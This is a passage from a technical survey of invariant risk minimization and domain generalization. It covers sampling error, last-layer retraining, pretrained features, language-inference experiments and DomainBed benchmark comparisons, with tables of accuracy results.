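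Both remedies also helped a ResNet-18 on ColoredObject, which places objects on colored backgrounds, and on CifarMnist, which joins a photograph to a digit that serves as the shortcut.

| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Sparse IRMv1 | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM without the shortcut | 87.9% | 83.7% |

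On ColoredObject, sparse IRMv1 nearly matches the network trained without the shortcut. On CifarMnist, it still trails that network by 20 points, so overfitting is probably not the only obstacle there.

### Sampling error without memorization

A small sample can also increase the error of a model too simple to memorize its training data. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fitted a linear regression with four inputs, two invariant and two environmental. Reducing the data from 5,000 examples to 500 raised the test error of IRMv1 from 2.2 to 13.8, while the error of a model given only the invariant inputs stayed near 1. Memorization is not the cause, because four weights cannot fit 500 noisy labels. More likely, invariant features look slightly variable in a small sample, as they did in the mean-matching experiments of Wang and colleagues.

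*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that an exact constraint can fail under small errors. It uses the two-bit model with three environments, whose digit-flip and color-flip rates are (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3). With these exact rates, IRM finds the digit predictor. Kamath and colleagues then imitated sampling error by changing each rate by at most 0.005, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). With the changed rates, IRM with a linear classifier returned the predictor that is always zero.

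Errors of this size are common. The standard error of a 25% flip rate is 0.5 percentage points with 7,500 examples and still 0.27 points with the 25,000 images in each Colored MNIST environment.

When data are limited, adding environments can leave an exact constraint without any useful solution, which is the opposite of their effect in the threshold theorem. With only the first two altered environments, the relaxed constraint has a useful solution, with a weight of about 0.40 on the digit and −0.08 on the color. The third environment adds a condition that no choice of the two weights can satisfy along with the earlier ones.

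IRMv1 was less sensitive to the alteration in the same example. Kamath and colleagues found that small penalty weights gave similar results on the exact and altered environments, but at some larger weight the predictor for the altered environments dropped abruptly to zero. A short calculation shows that this happens at a weight of roughly 10,000. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the weight could increase with the sample size at a suitable rate.

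The two-bit model gives a possible value for that rate. Sampling error leaves the digit predictor with a penalty proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the largest safe weight grows in proportion to $n$. The smallest weight that rejects the color is proportional to $1/\text{gap}^2$, as the section on image tasks showed. A usable weight therefore exists only if $n$ is larger than some multiple of $1/\text{gap}^2$. Zhou, Li and colleagues derived the same dependence for a linear-Gaussian model.

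This also helps to interpret Choe and colleagues' experiment, which divided 50,000 images among up to ten environments. With ten environments of 5,000 images each, the standard error of the digit-flip rate is about 0.006, while the color-flip rates have a standard deviation of 0.064. The color-flip rate still varies across environments about ten times as much as the digit-flip rate appears to, so the loss in accuracy should be small, and it was less than two points.

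Small batches add noise to the penalty even when the dataset is huge. With 50 examples per environment in each batch, the squared gradient of the digit predictor in Colored MNIST averages 0.0045, although its true value is zero. The average for the color predictor is 0.015, about half of which is noise.

### An interpolating model that acts like a regularized one

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) identify another way that having many parameters can make a model rely more on environmental features. They study ERM with the squared loss and a single environment. In their setup, the label depends only on the invariant features and noise, and the environmental features are correlated with the invariant ones.

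With many more examples than dimensions and no regularization, ordinary linear regression gives the environmental features almost no influence, because they add no information. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, does not have this property.

Suppose the label equals one invariant feature of variance 1, and one environmental feature of variance 1 has correlation $\alpha$ with it. With unlimited data and ridge strength $\lambda$, the weight on the environmental feature is

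$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha=0.9$, this is 0 without regularization, 0.23 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.28 at $\lambda=1$, and it returns to 0 as $\lambda$ becomes very large. Ridge regression spreads the prediction over correlated features because two moderate weights have a smaller squared length than one large weight.

The main theorem on overparameterization concerns a random-features model, which passes the input through a fixed random layer with $p$ units and trains only the linear layer on top. If $p$ is sufficiently larger than the number of examples $n$, and $n$ is proportional to the input dimension $2d$, the model makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs, with strength

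$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the explicit regularization, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function, and $\tilde\mu$ measures its nonlinear part. The first term remains when $\lambda$ is zero, so a model that fits all its noisy training labels without explicit regularization behaves on new inputs like a regularized linear regression.

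With $2d=800$ and $n=2{,}000$, the hidden regularization is 0.04 when the nonlinear-to-linear ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ is 0.1, and 0.004 when the ratio is 0.01. Bombari and Mondelli simulated models using two activation functions with about these ratios. Without explicit regularization, the model with the more nonlinear activation learned a clear environmental correlation, and the other learned almost none. Two-layer networks trained on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also kept a substantial environmental correlation with almost no regularization.

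In this one case, a linear analysis provably transfers to a nonlinear interpolating model. But the first layer stays fixed during training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same formula in a network that learns its features. The equivalence also covers only ERM, so it doesn't show how an invariance penalty would change the solution.

### Models with too much data to memorize

The interpolation theorem does not apply to a model trained on so much data that it cannot fit every example. Such a model still gets many exceptions wrong, and the penalty stays above zero because the frequency of exceptions differs between environments. The analyses that assume unlimited data, including those that predict failure, then become relevant again. More images would not add the environments that the Gaussian threshold requires or change the relaxed constraint that fails in the two-bit model.

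With plentiful data, whether a model uses environmental features depends on what the invariant features leave unexplained. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression problem, the invariant features leave only random noise unexplained, so unregularized linear regression almost ignores the environmental features when data is plentiful. In Colored MNIST, the color carries information about the flipped labels that the digit lacks, so ERM would use color even with unlimited images.

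A model can also rely on a shortcut when the invariant features determine the label completely, as happens without any memorization in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model. The penalty also stays small if the shortcut is very reliable. For example, if the shortcut is wrong in 0.5% of the examples in one environment and 1.5% in the other, a predictor that relies on it with the best average confidence has a squared gradient of about 0.0005 in each environment, one-fourteenth that of the color predictor in Colored MNIST. Collecting more examples from the same environments would make this estimate more precise but would not increase it.

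Yoshida and Slavakis address this shortage of variety by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty across data distributions, in effect creating more diverse environments. An experimenter could separate the two problems in a network by first enlarging the dataset until accuracy on new images from the training environments matches training accuracy, then varying the number of environments and how much they differ.

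## Experiments that freeze the features and retrain the last layer

The last layer of a classification network is a linear predictor. When an experimenter trains a network, freezes all the other layers and retrains only the last one, the retraining only changes how fixed features are weighted, as in the linear theory. It can therefore show whether the network fails in a new environment because it lacks the right features or because it has them but weights them badly. The linear theorems address only the second explanation.

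### Letting only the last layer see the test environment

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), who had earlier proved the threshold theorem, compared the two explanations in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They used image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite in which each dataset contains several environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With one environment held out for testing, they compared three procedures:

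1. **No access.** Fine-tune a ResNet-50 on the training environments with ERM.
2. **Last-layer access.** Freeze the features from the first procedure and fit a new linear classifier to images from all environments, including the test environment.
3. **Full access.** Train the whole network on images from all environments.

The classifier was always scored on new images, even when it had seen others from the same environment. Last-layer access raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best results without access. It usually came close to full access and sometimes beat it, but it fell about 5 points short in a few test environments. These accuracies are a lower bound on what the features can support, since a nonlinear classifier might do better.

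A ResNet-50 represents each image as 2,048 numbers, which might be enough for a linear classifier to fit almost anything. As a control, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained the last layer with the same access on top of a pretrained network that they had not fine-tuned. Accuracy was not reliably good, so fine-tuning with ERM must have contributed something. When they narrowed the final feature layer, the overall pattern persisted, but the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank once the layer was much narrower.

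The experiment shows that one linear classifier can work well in every environment, but such a classifier need not satisfy the IRM constraint, because it could be accurate in every environment without being optimal in any of them. To see how much the best classifiers differ, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one to each environment and measured the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages were 0.78 to 0.86 on PACS, a dataset with four image styles, 0.59 to 0.69 on Office-Home and only 0.20 to 0.44 on VLCS. Part of this difference between classifiers must be sampling error, because many environments had fewer images than features. Comparing classifiers fitted to two random halves of one environment would show how much.

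### Fitting the last layer without test data

Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed a way to find a good classifier without access to the test environment, called domain-adjusted regression (DARE). If the frozen features $x$ have mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$ in environment $e$, and there are $k$ classes, DARE solves

$$\min_\beta\sum_{e}\mathbb E_e\Big[\ell\big(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for every } e.$$

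The matrix $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in each environment. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the constraint makes these equal for all classes at the environment's mean, so a shift of the mean cannot favor any class. The test environment's covariance is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training environments' rescaling matrices. DARE can adjust and keep a feature whose scale changes between environments, whereas IRM would discard it.

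The accompanying theory treats frozen features as a linear function of underlying variables, with a different linear map and mean shift in each environment. Most of the theory does not require the variables to be Gaussian. If the means shift in $r$ independent directions, $r$ environments are enough to find the best worst-case predictor, one fewer than in the threshold theorem. With only $E < r$ environments, the bound on the extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt E$, so the theory predicts gradual improvement as well as a threshold.

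That bound depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance of the shifts divided by the largest variance in any one direction. If there are ten directions and each has half the variance of the one before, the effective rank is only about 2. But the bound also divides by the smallest gap between consecutive variances, which makes it 512 times larger in this example. The bound therefore supports gradual improvement, but not a prediction of how many environments a real dataset needs.

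The next table gives accuracy on frozen features, averaged over the test environments of each dataset. Reweighted ERM gives every training environment the same total weight, regardless of its size. Group DRO concentrates on the environment or group with the highest loss.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | Group DRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
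| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 40.2% | 42.4% |

In earlier end-to-end training, IRM and Group DRO trailed ERM by 5 to 10 points in some DomainNet environments. On frozen features, both did at least slightly better than ERM in those environments, which suggests that the shortfall came from feature learning or optimization.

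IRM's improvement over ERM is not evidence that its penalty works. Reweighted ERM performed almost identically without a penalty, and IRM's accuracy tended to fall as the penalty weight grew. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from weighting environments equally, which both methods do.

The threshold theorem predicts that the penalty will be useless if three to five training environments are too few. Interpolation could also have made the penalty ineffective, because the last layer was trained on features of the same images as the network, and the network had probably already fitted most of their labels.

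### Retraining on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, study a setting in which a few training examples contradict the shortcut. They train a network with ERM, discard its last layer and fit a new one to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, where a group is a combination of class and environmental feature, such as waterbirds on land.

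In the Gaussian model, balancing the data corresponds to an environment with $\mu_e=0$, where the environmental features carry no signal, so plain ERM finds the optimal invariant predictor. The experiment therefore tests whether the network has usable features but does not test any invariance objective.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The third and fourth columns show results from retraining the last layer on a balanced part of the original training set. For the fourth, the initial training of the network excluded the minority groups, in which the shortcut is misleading.

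| Dataset and shortcut | ERM | Retrained on training data | Same, but network trained without minority groups | Retrained on held-out data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, hair color: gender | 46.9% | 80.7% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs: negation words | 65.9% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
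| CivilComments, toxicity: identity terms | 55.6% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining on held-out data matches or comes close to Group DRO, which trains the whole network using group labels. Retraining on the network's original training data works less well, especially on CivilComments. On three of the four datasets, it works better if the minority examples were left out of that original training. A likely reason is that once a network has memorized these examples, their features no longer show that the shortcut fails.

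In some cases, many of the useful features came from pretraining rather than from ERM on the target dataset. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% for a pretrained network without fine-tuning, compared with 53.9% for a network trained from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, the network trained from scratch did better, with 85.0% compared with 73.1%.

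Good accuracy after retraining also does not prove that the network learned the invariant feature during training, because features learned for one simple task can apparently support another. In one control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on images of the digits 0 and 1, then retrained the last layer to recognize a different object in the lower half of a combined image. The retrained networks distinguished 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1%, and cars from trucks with 61.4%.

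Networks trained on the combined images did better than this control when the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, but they did no better on the clothing and vehicle tasks when it agreed in every example. On digits in five colors, worst-group accuracy after retraining also fell, from 93.8% when color agreed with the label 80% of the time to 77.3% when it always agreed. These results are compatible with the earlier evidence that ERM can learn invariant features poorly if the shortcut is reliable enough.

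Retraining more than the last layer gave worse results on these small balanced datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.1% to 35.6% when all layers were trained from scratch. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes a related method that selects features from all layers and keeps mostly those from the deeper ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that retraining has a more basic limitation because it needs a balanced dataset unaffected by the shortcut.

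### An algorithm from the Gaussian model on real features

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) does not need balanced data, only environment labels. Haoxiang Wang, Haozhe Si and colleagues derived it from the Gaussian model in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. One version, ISR-Cov, uses the differences between covariance matrices described in the section on Gaussian models. The other, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

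1. Compute the mean feature vector of one class in each training environment.
2. Find the directions in which these means differ. In the Gaussian model, only environmental features can cause such differences.
3. Remove those directions and fit an ordinary linear classifier to the rest.

ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM, but neither version of ISR has to optimize a nonconvex penalty. On the small-margin unit test, both versions reached the best possible error with more than five environments. On the cows and camels test, where IRMv1 did poorly, they needed only a few environments, probably because the five background features in that test share a single mean direction, so the class means differ along only one line.

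Haoxiang Wang and colleagues then applied ISR to features from trained networks. For Waterbirds, they treated the two kinds of background as two environments. This does not quite match the Gaussian model, because both classes have the same background within each environment. The background predicts the label in the pooled data only because waterbirds are much more common in one environment than in the other. ISR-Mean can still work, since it requires only that a class's mean features change with the background.

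| Features | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

The numbers are again worst-group accuracies. The first three rows use networks trained with ERM, and the last uses a frozen CLIP model pretrained to match images with captions. ISR improved on the original classifier in all four cases, so at least some of the structure in the Gaussian model is useful for real features. On networks already trained with Group DRO, ISR changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by less than half a point.

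These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than the unit tests are. With two environments, ISR-Mean can find only one environmental direction, so the researchers assumed that there was only one. For ISR-Cov, they tuned the number of directions. They also shrank the features along the environmental directions instead of removing those directions entirely, and they stopped training each ResNet and BERT network at its best worst-group validation accuracy. ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on ResNet features but much worse on CLIP features, so it is unclear whether means or covariances generally carry more information about what changes between environments.

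### What usable features leave open

Neither Rosenfeld and colleagues nor Haoxiang Wang and colleagues tested whether the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The final features of a standard ResNet-50 cannot be exactly Gaussian because they are averages of nonnegative numbers. A weighted sum of many such features could still be close to Gaussian, and logistic regression uses the features only through weighted sums.

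IRMv1 may fail even when the features are not Gaussian. With a single output score, its constraint requires one gradient to be zero in each training environment, so three environments and 2,048 features give three equations for 2,048 unknown weights. This suggests that the constraint rules out very few linear predictors, whatever the distribution of the features, though it does not prove that the permitted predictors use environmental features.

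Kirichenko and colleagues measured linear structure more directly by giving a trained network Waterbirds images, the same birds on a plain background, and the same backgrounds without birds. The network's score for the full image was close to the sum of the other two scores. In the Gaussian model, the contributions of the invariant and environmental features also add up. However, Waterbirds images consist of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, which probably makes bird and background easier to separate than in ordinary photographs.

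With three training environments, the means of one class can reveal at most two environmental directions. Several classes can reveal more if their means move independently. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends ISR to $k$ classes, and the extended method needs only about $d_e/k+1$ environments to identify $d_e$ environmental directions. With the seven classes of PACS, three environments could identify up to 14 directions. This is more favorable than the two-class threshold suggests, but the number of environmental directions in the features remains unknown.

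Whether covariances differ between environments also matters, because the threshold applies to every method if only the means differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the test environment's rescaling matrix with the average from the training environments. The average's squared error was 1.6% to 9.4% of the test matrix's squared size in 11 of 12 cases, and 21.7% for the sketches in PACS. The feature means varied so much that using the training average as a guess for the test mean lowered accuracy substantially. These features therefore seem closer to the difficult case in which mostly the means change.

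The evidence for stable covariances has two weaknesses. To make the matrices invertible, Rosenfeld and colleagues mixed each covariance with 10% of the identity matrix, which makes low-variance directions look alike across environments. They also pooled the classes, but the theory concerns the covariance within each class.

The main difficulty remains finding the right classifier without test data. DARE gained at most about 3 points over ERM on average, while retraining the last layer with test data gained 10 to 15. The two figures come from different hyperparameter searches, but the gap is large. It could mean that the training environments do not identify the right weights, as the threshold theorem would predict, or that the features of memorized training images hide them. Fitting the last layer only to held-out images from the training environments would help distinguish these explanations.

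### Features from large pretrained models

Recent pretrained models can greatly reduce the problem. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen features from small and large versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the last two of which learn from images without labels. They compared ordinary ERM with a version that also receives a short description of the image's style, such as "a pencil sketch". The table gives average test accuracy on PACS.

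| Model family | Small model: ERM | Small model: with description | Large model: ERM | Large model: with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

In all three families, the description helps less as models get larger. Zhu and colleagues explain this by assuming that a single classifier is optimal for every style. Under that assumption, knowing the style cannot lower the best achievable error, so it can help only if the model is too limited to represent that classifier.

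The experiment does not test an invariance penalty, but a penalty could improve on ERM with large CLIP features by at most 1.4 points on this dataset. The test styles may also not be new to CLIP, since its training images from the web probably include many drawings and paintings.

Larger models cannot solve the problem if the correct label depends on the environment. Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring information about the environment then raises the error by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in probability between the best label and the next best, and $\epsilon$ is how often two randomly drawn environment descriptions lead to different best labels. With $\gamma=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, the error rises by at least 6 percentage points.

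In a sentiment task where annotators often disagreed about the same sentence, a fine-tuned BERT model reached 49.1% accuracy with ERM and 48.1% with IRM. Adding a description of the annotator raised accuracy to 90.5%. A classifier given only the sentence could not match this accuracy, no matter how good its features were.

PACS also differs from Waterbirds in that it changes the style of the images instead of adding a misleading background. On Waterbirds, the ERM classifier on frozen CLIP features reached only 53.0% worst-group accuracy, so features from a large pretrained model do not by themselves stop a last layer from using a shortcut.

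Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in medical images when a model had stable features from the start. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, they used a frozen network whose features change little between scanners and imaging methods. A model that outlined organs from these features alone did no better than one trained on raw images with extensive augmentation. Stable features can omit useful information, and they prove that, under their assumptions, this limits the accuracy of any predictor that uses only those features.

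Giving the model both the raw image and the stable features did not solve the problem, because ERM relied on the raw image, which was more informative in training. Diaz and colleagues therefore hide randomly chosen input channels during training, so the model sometimes has to predict without the raw image. Their model has 36.9 million trainable weights, far more than a linear last layer, but ERM's behavior resembles that of a linear classifier on frozen rich features, which still relied on color in Colored MNIST.

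## Natural datasets and benchmarks

Diaz and colleagues knew in advance which of their features were stable, but in most natural datasets nobody knows this or how often a shortcut will fail at test time. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov moved towards natural data in three steps, so we can see where IRMv1's advantage over ERM shrinks.

### From a synthetic bias to a natural one

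The task is natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis. Superficial cues often predict the label. For example, a negation word in the hypothesis suggests a contradiction. In each experiment, a cue agreed with the label at different rates in two training environments and always suggested the wrong label at test time.

1. **Synthetic text, synthetic cue.** The premise and the hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if they match. An extra letter agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. Dranker and colleagues also flipped about a quarter of the training labels. The model is a small network.
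2. **Natural text, synthetic cue.** The sentence pairs come from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. A special token before the hypothesis agrees with the label 70% and 90% of the time. The model is BERT, a pretrained language model, with all its layers trainable.
3. **Natural text, natural cue.** Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model that saw only the hypothesis, then varied the share of examples it got right. They did the same for word overlap between the sentences, using a second dataset, MNLI.

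The table gives results on examples with a misleading cue. The last row is an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the others are accuracies.

| Data and cue | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters, extra letter | 0% | 100% |
| SNLI, added token | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, cues in the hypothesis | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MNLI, word overlap | 62.7% | 64.1% |

Most of the advantage disappeared between the first and second rows, while the cue was still synthetic, mainly because the cue became less reliable relative to the real task. In the letter task, the cue agreed with the training labels 85% of the time on average and the true rule only 75%. On SNLI, the token agreed with the label 80% of the time, but a BERT model trained without added tokens reached about 89% accuracy, so relying on the token helped ERM less.

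IRMv1 also became less effective. The model trained without tokens scored 88.9% on the test with misleading tokens, so IRMv1 recovered less than half of the 9.8 points that ERM lost. In the two-bit model with logistic loss, IRMv1 can favor a shortcut if the invariant feature is wrong less than 7.7% of the time. BERT's error of about 11% on new sentences is above that threshold, but its error on the training sentences, where the penalty is applied, is probably lower. The comparison is only suggestive because BERT's task has three classes and a much richer input than the two-bit model.

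With natural cues, the gains were about the size of the variation between random seeds, or smaller. IRMv1 also lost 6 points on SNLI examples where the cue was correct. Shortcuts explain only part of the low accuracy on misleading examples, because human annotators also agreed much less about these examples. An environment with more of them therefore probably has noisier labels, so even the right features would be less reliable there, which would violate the assumption behind IRM.

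The improvement also did not extend to other test sets. IRMv1 did worse than ERM on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, and the two methods performed equally well on a set with rewritten premises.

Dranker and colleagues then varied three conditions separately. IRMv1 improved as more examples contained the cue. Stronger cues hurt ERM more than IRMv1. Small datasets hurt IRMv1, which beat ERM on word overlap only with the largest training set. This effect of dataset size agrees with the sample-size experiments on Colored MNIST. In the smaller experiments with natural cues, some IRMv1 runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on training data. The collapse resembles the outcome in the theorem, where a heavily penalized network learns neither feature, although BERT starts from pretrained weights.

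### Larger gains with a frozen text encoder

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* found much larger gains. It used a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear layer on its 768 features. The experiments covered book reviews, news articles and film plots, and produced the shortcut in three ways:

- The label determines an inserted word.
- A hidden common cause affects both the label and an inserted word.
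- The selection of examples makes a feature and the label occur together.

The relation between the shortcut and the label reversed at test time. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new data from the training environments, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points.

Another experiment used the natural association between gender and profession in a collection of 397,000 biographies. The classifier had to distinguish two professions, one typically male and one typically female. Gender matched this pattern in 99% of the examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the association was reversed at test. Across ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), because the text separates similar professions less clearly. For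 attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 reached 47.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Several differences from the SNLI experiments could explain these gains. The study flipped 20% of the labels in the experiments where the label determines the inserted word, and 25% in the biographies. As in the letter task, this made the real signal less reliable. As the share of flipped labels increased, ERM got worse while IRMv1 changed little. A linear layer also cannot memorize the tens of thousands of examples in the nine main experiments, so the penalty stays active.

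The result is close to what the linear theory predicts for a single environmental dimension, where two environments are enough. IRMv1 imposes only two equations on the 768 weights of a binary classifier, but these were evidently enough when only one shortcut varied. The experiments do not show whether the gains would persist if the whole encoder were trained. Repeating the SNLI experiment with a frozen BERT, and separately with flipped labels, would show which of these two differences matters more.

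### DomainBed and the choice of a model

IRM's reputation for doing no better than ERM comes from image benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) because earlier papers had compared methods using different networks, datasets and tuning.

The first version of DomainBed compared nine methods on seven image datasets. Two, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits, are synthetic. The others include PACS, Office-Home and photographs of wild animals from different camera locations. DomainBed holds out each environment in turn for testing and trains on the rest. For the natural images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard data augmentation. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method and test environment and repeated the whole study three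 times, which required training 45,900 networks.

They compared three rules for choosing among the settings:

- **Training-environment validation** chooses the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** omits each training environment in turn, chooses the setting that works best on the omitted ones, and retrains on all of them.
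- **Test-environment validation** chooses by accuracy in the test environment, using only the final network of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it shows whether a search produced a good network.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | DomainNet: ERM | DomainNet: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
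| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 41.6% | 36.0% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% under the first rule and 70.2% under the last, although both rules were applied to the same 20 networks. The search had found good networks, but validation on the training environments did not select them. When the reversed environment is the test, color predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time in training and the digit only 75%, so the first rule favors networks that use color.

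The averages also don't show how much the three test environments differ. When the reversed environment is part of the training data, color agrees with the label only about half the time overall, so using it would do little to reduce ERM's training error. If both methods score about 73% in the two ordinary test environments under either validation rule, the averages imply about 10% in the reversed environment for both methods under the first rule. Under test-environment validation, they imply about 30% for ERM and 65% for IRM.

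The near-tie in the last row of the table depends entirely on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points below ERM under that row's selection rule. Under training-environment validation, most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet. Without DomainNet and Colored MNIST, the two averages differ by 0.2 points.

The conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), expanded the comparison to 14 methods and 58,000 networks. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule, and no improvement was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods can behave like ERM at some hyperparameter settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. Validation on the training environments favors such settings whenever the penalty lowers training accuracy, so the protocol tends to make the methods' scores more similar.

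### Comparisons in 2026

Later papers can rerun older methods or copy their published scores. A copied IRM score from 2021 adds no new evidence, and it may reflect different tuning from the method it is compared with. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran nine methods with the same tuning protocol, training 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video, sound and text, but they did not include IRM.

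They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits some tasks better than others. The best method beat ERM by one percentage point in sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%) and by about eight in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). No method was consistently best, and one of the strongest in action recognition did worse than ERM in diagnosing motor faults. The results suggest that many claimed improvements shrink under a common protocol, but they include no new test of IRM.

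*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) questions whether one invariance should hold across all environments. It studies features whose distribution given the label must be the same in every environment, and proves that adding environments cannot increase the information that the best such features carry about the label. In its experiments with a fixed training budget, test accuracy rose and then fell as the number of environments grew.

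This can be consistent with the threshold theorem, even though more environments help in that theorem. Removing a shortcut also removes information about the training label, which hurts if the feature would have helped at test time. The requirement is also stricter than IRM's, so falling accuracy under it does not show that IRM would get worse too.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) focuses on class frequencies, which the Gaussian model keeps fixed. Its bound on the error in a new environment includes a separate term for changes in these frequencies. Such changes could hurt IRM because they shift the constant term in the Gaussian model's log-odds. If a class makes up 50% of one environment and 80% of another, the constant term differs by $\log 4\approx1.39$. No single classifier is then optimal in both environments,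 even if it uses only the features that are invariant in the model. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* avoided this problem by keeping its classes balanced.

### Why parity is weak evidence for the Gaussian analysis

IRM's parity with ERM on DomainBed is compatible with the threshold theorem, since most of the datasets provide only three to five training environments. But several other explanations predict the same result:

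| Explanation | Why IRM would resemble ERM | A test that could separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few environments | A combination of environmental features satisfies the constraint | Add environments that differ in new directions |
| Poor optimization | Training does not reach the invariant predictor, even if the objective prefers it | Keep the objective and change the starting point or schedule |
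| Interpolation | The network fits every training image and the penalty vanishes | Measure the penalty on new images from the training environments |
| Model selection | Validation rejects networks that ignore the shortcut | Apply different selection rules to the same networks |
| Mild test environments | The shortcut still works at test time | Test with the shortcut's relation to the label reversed |

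A result supports a theory only if it is less likely under rival theories. Suppose parity has a 95% chance if the threshold theorem explains a dataset and an 85% chance if something else does. Observing parity then multiplies the odds that the theorem is the explanation by only 1.12.

Two datasets provide direct evidence for other explanations. Selection accounts for most of IRM's poor score on Colored MNIST. IRM's deficit on DomainNet disappeared when Rosenfeld and colleagues trained only the last layer, which suggests that the cause was feature learning or optimization. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that standard evaluations do not reveal which factors cause poor performance, and proposes splitting the error into components with different causes.

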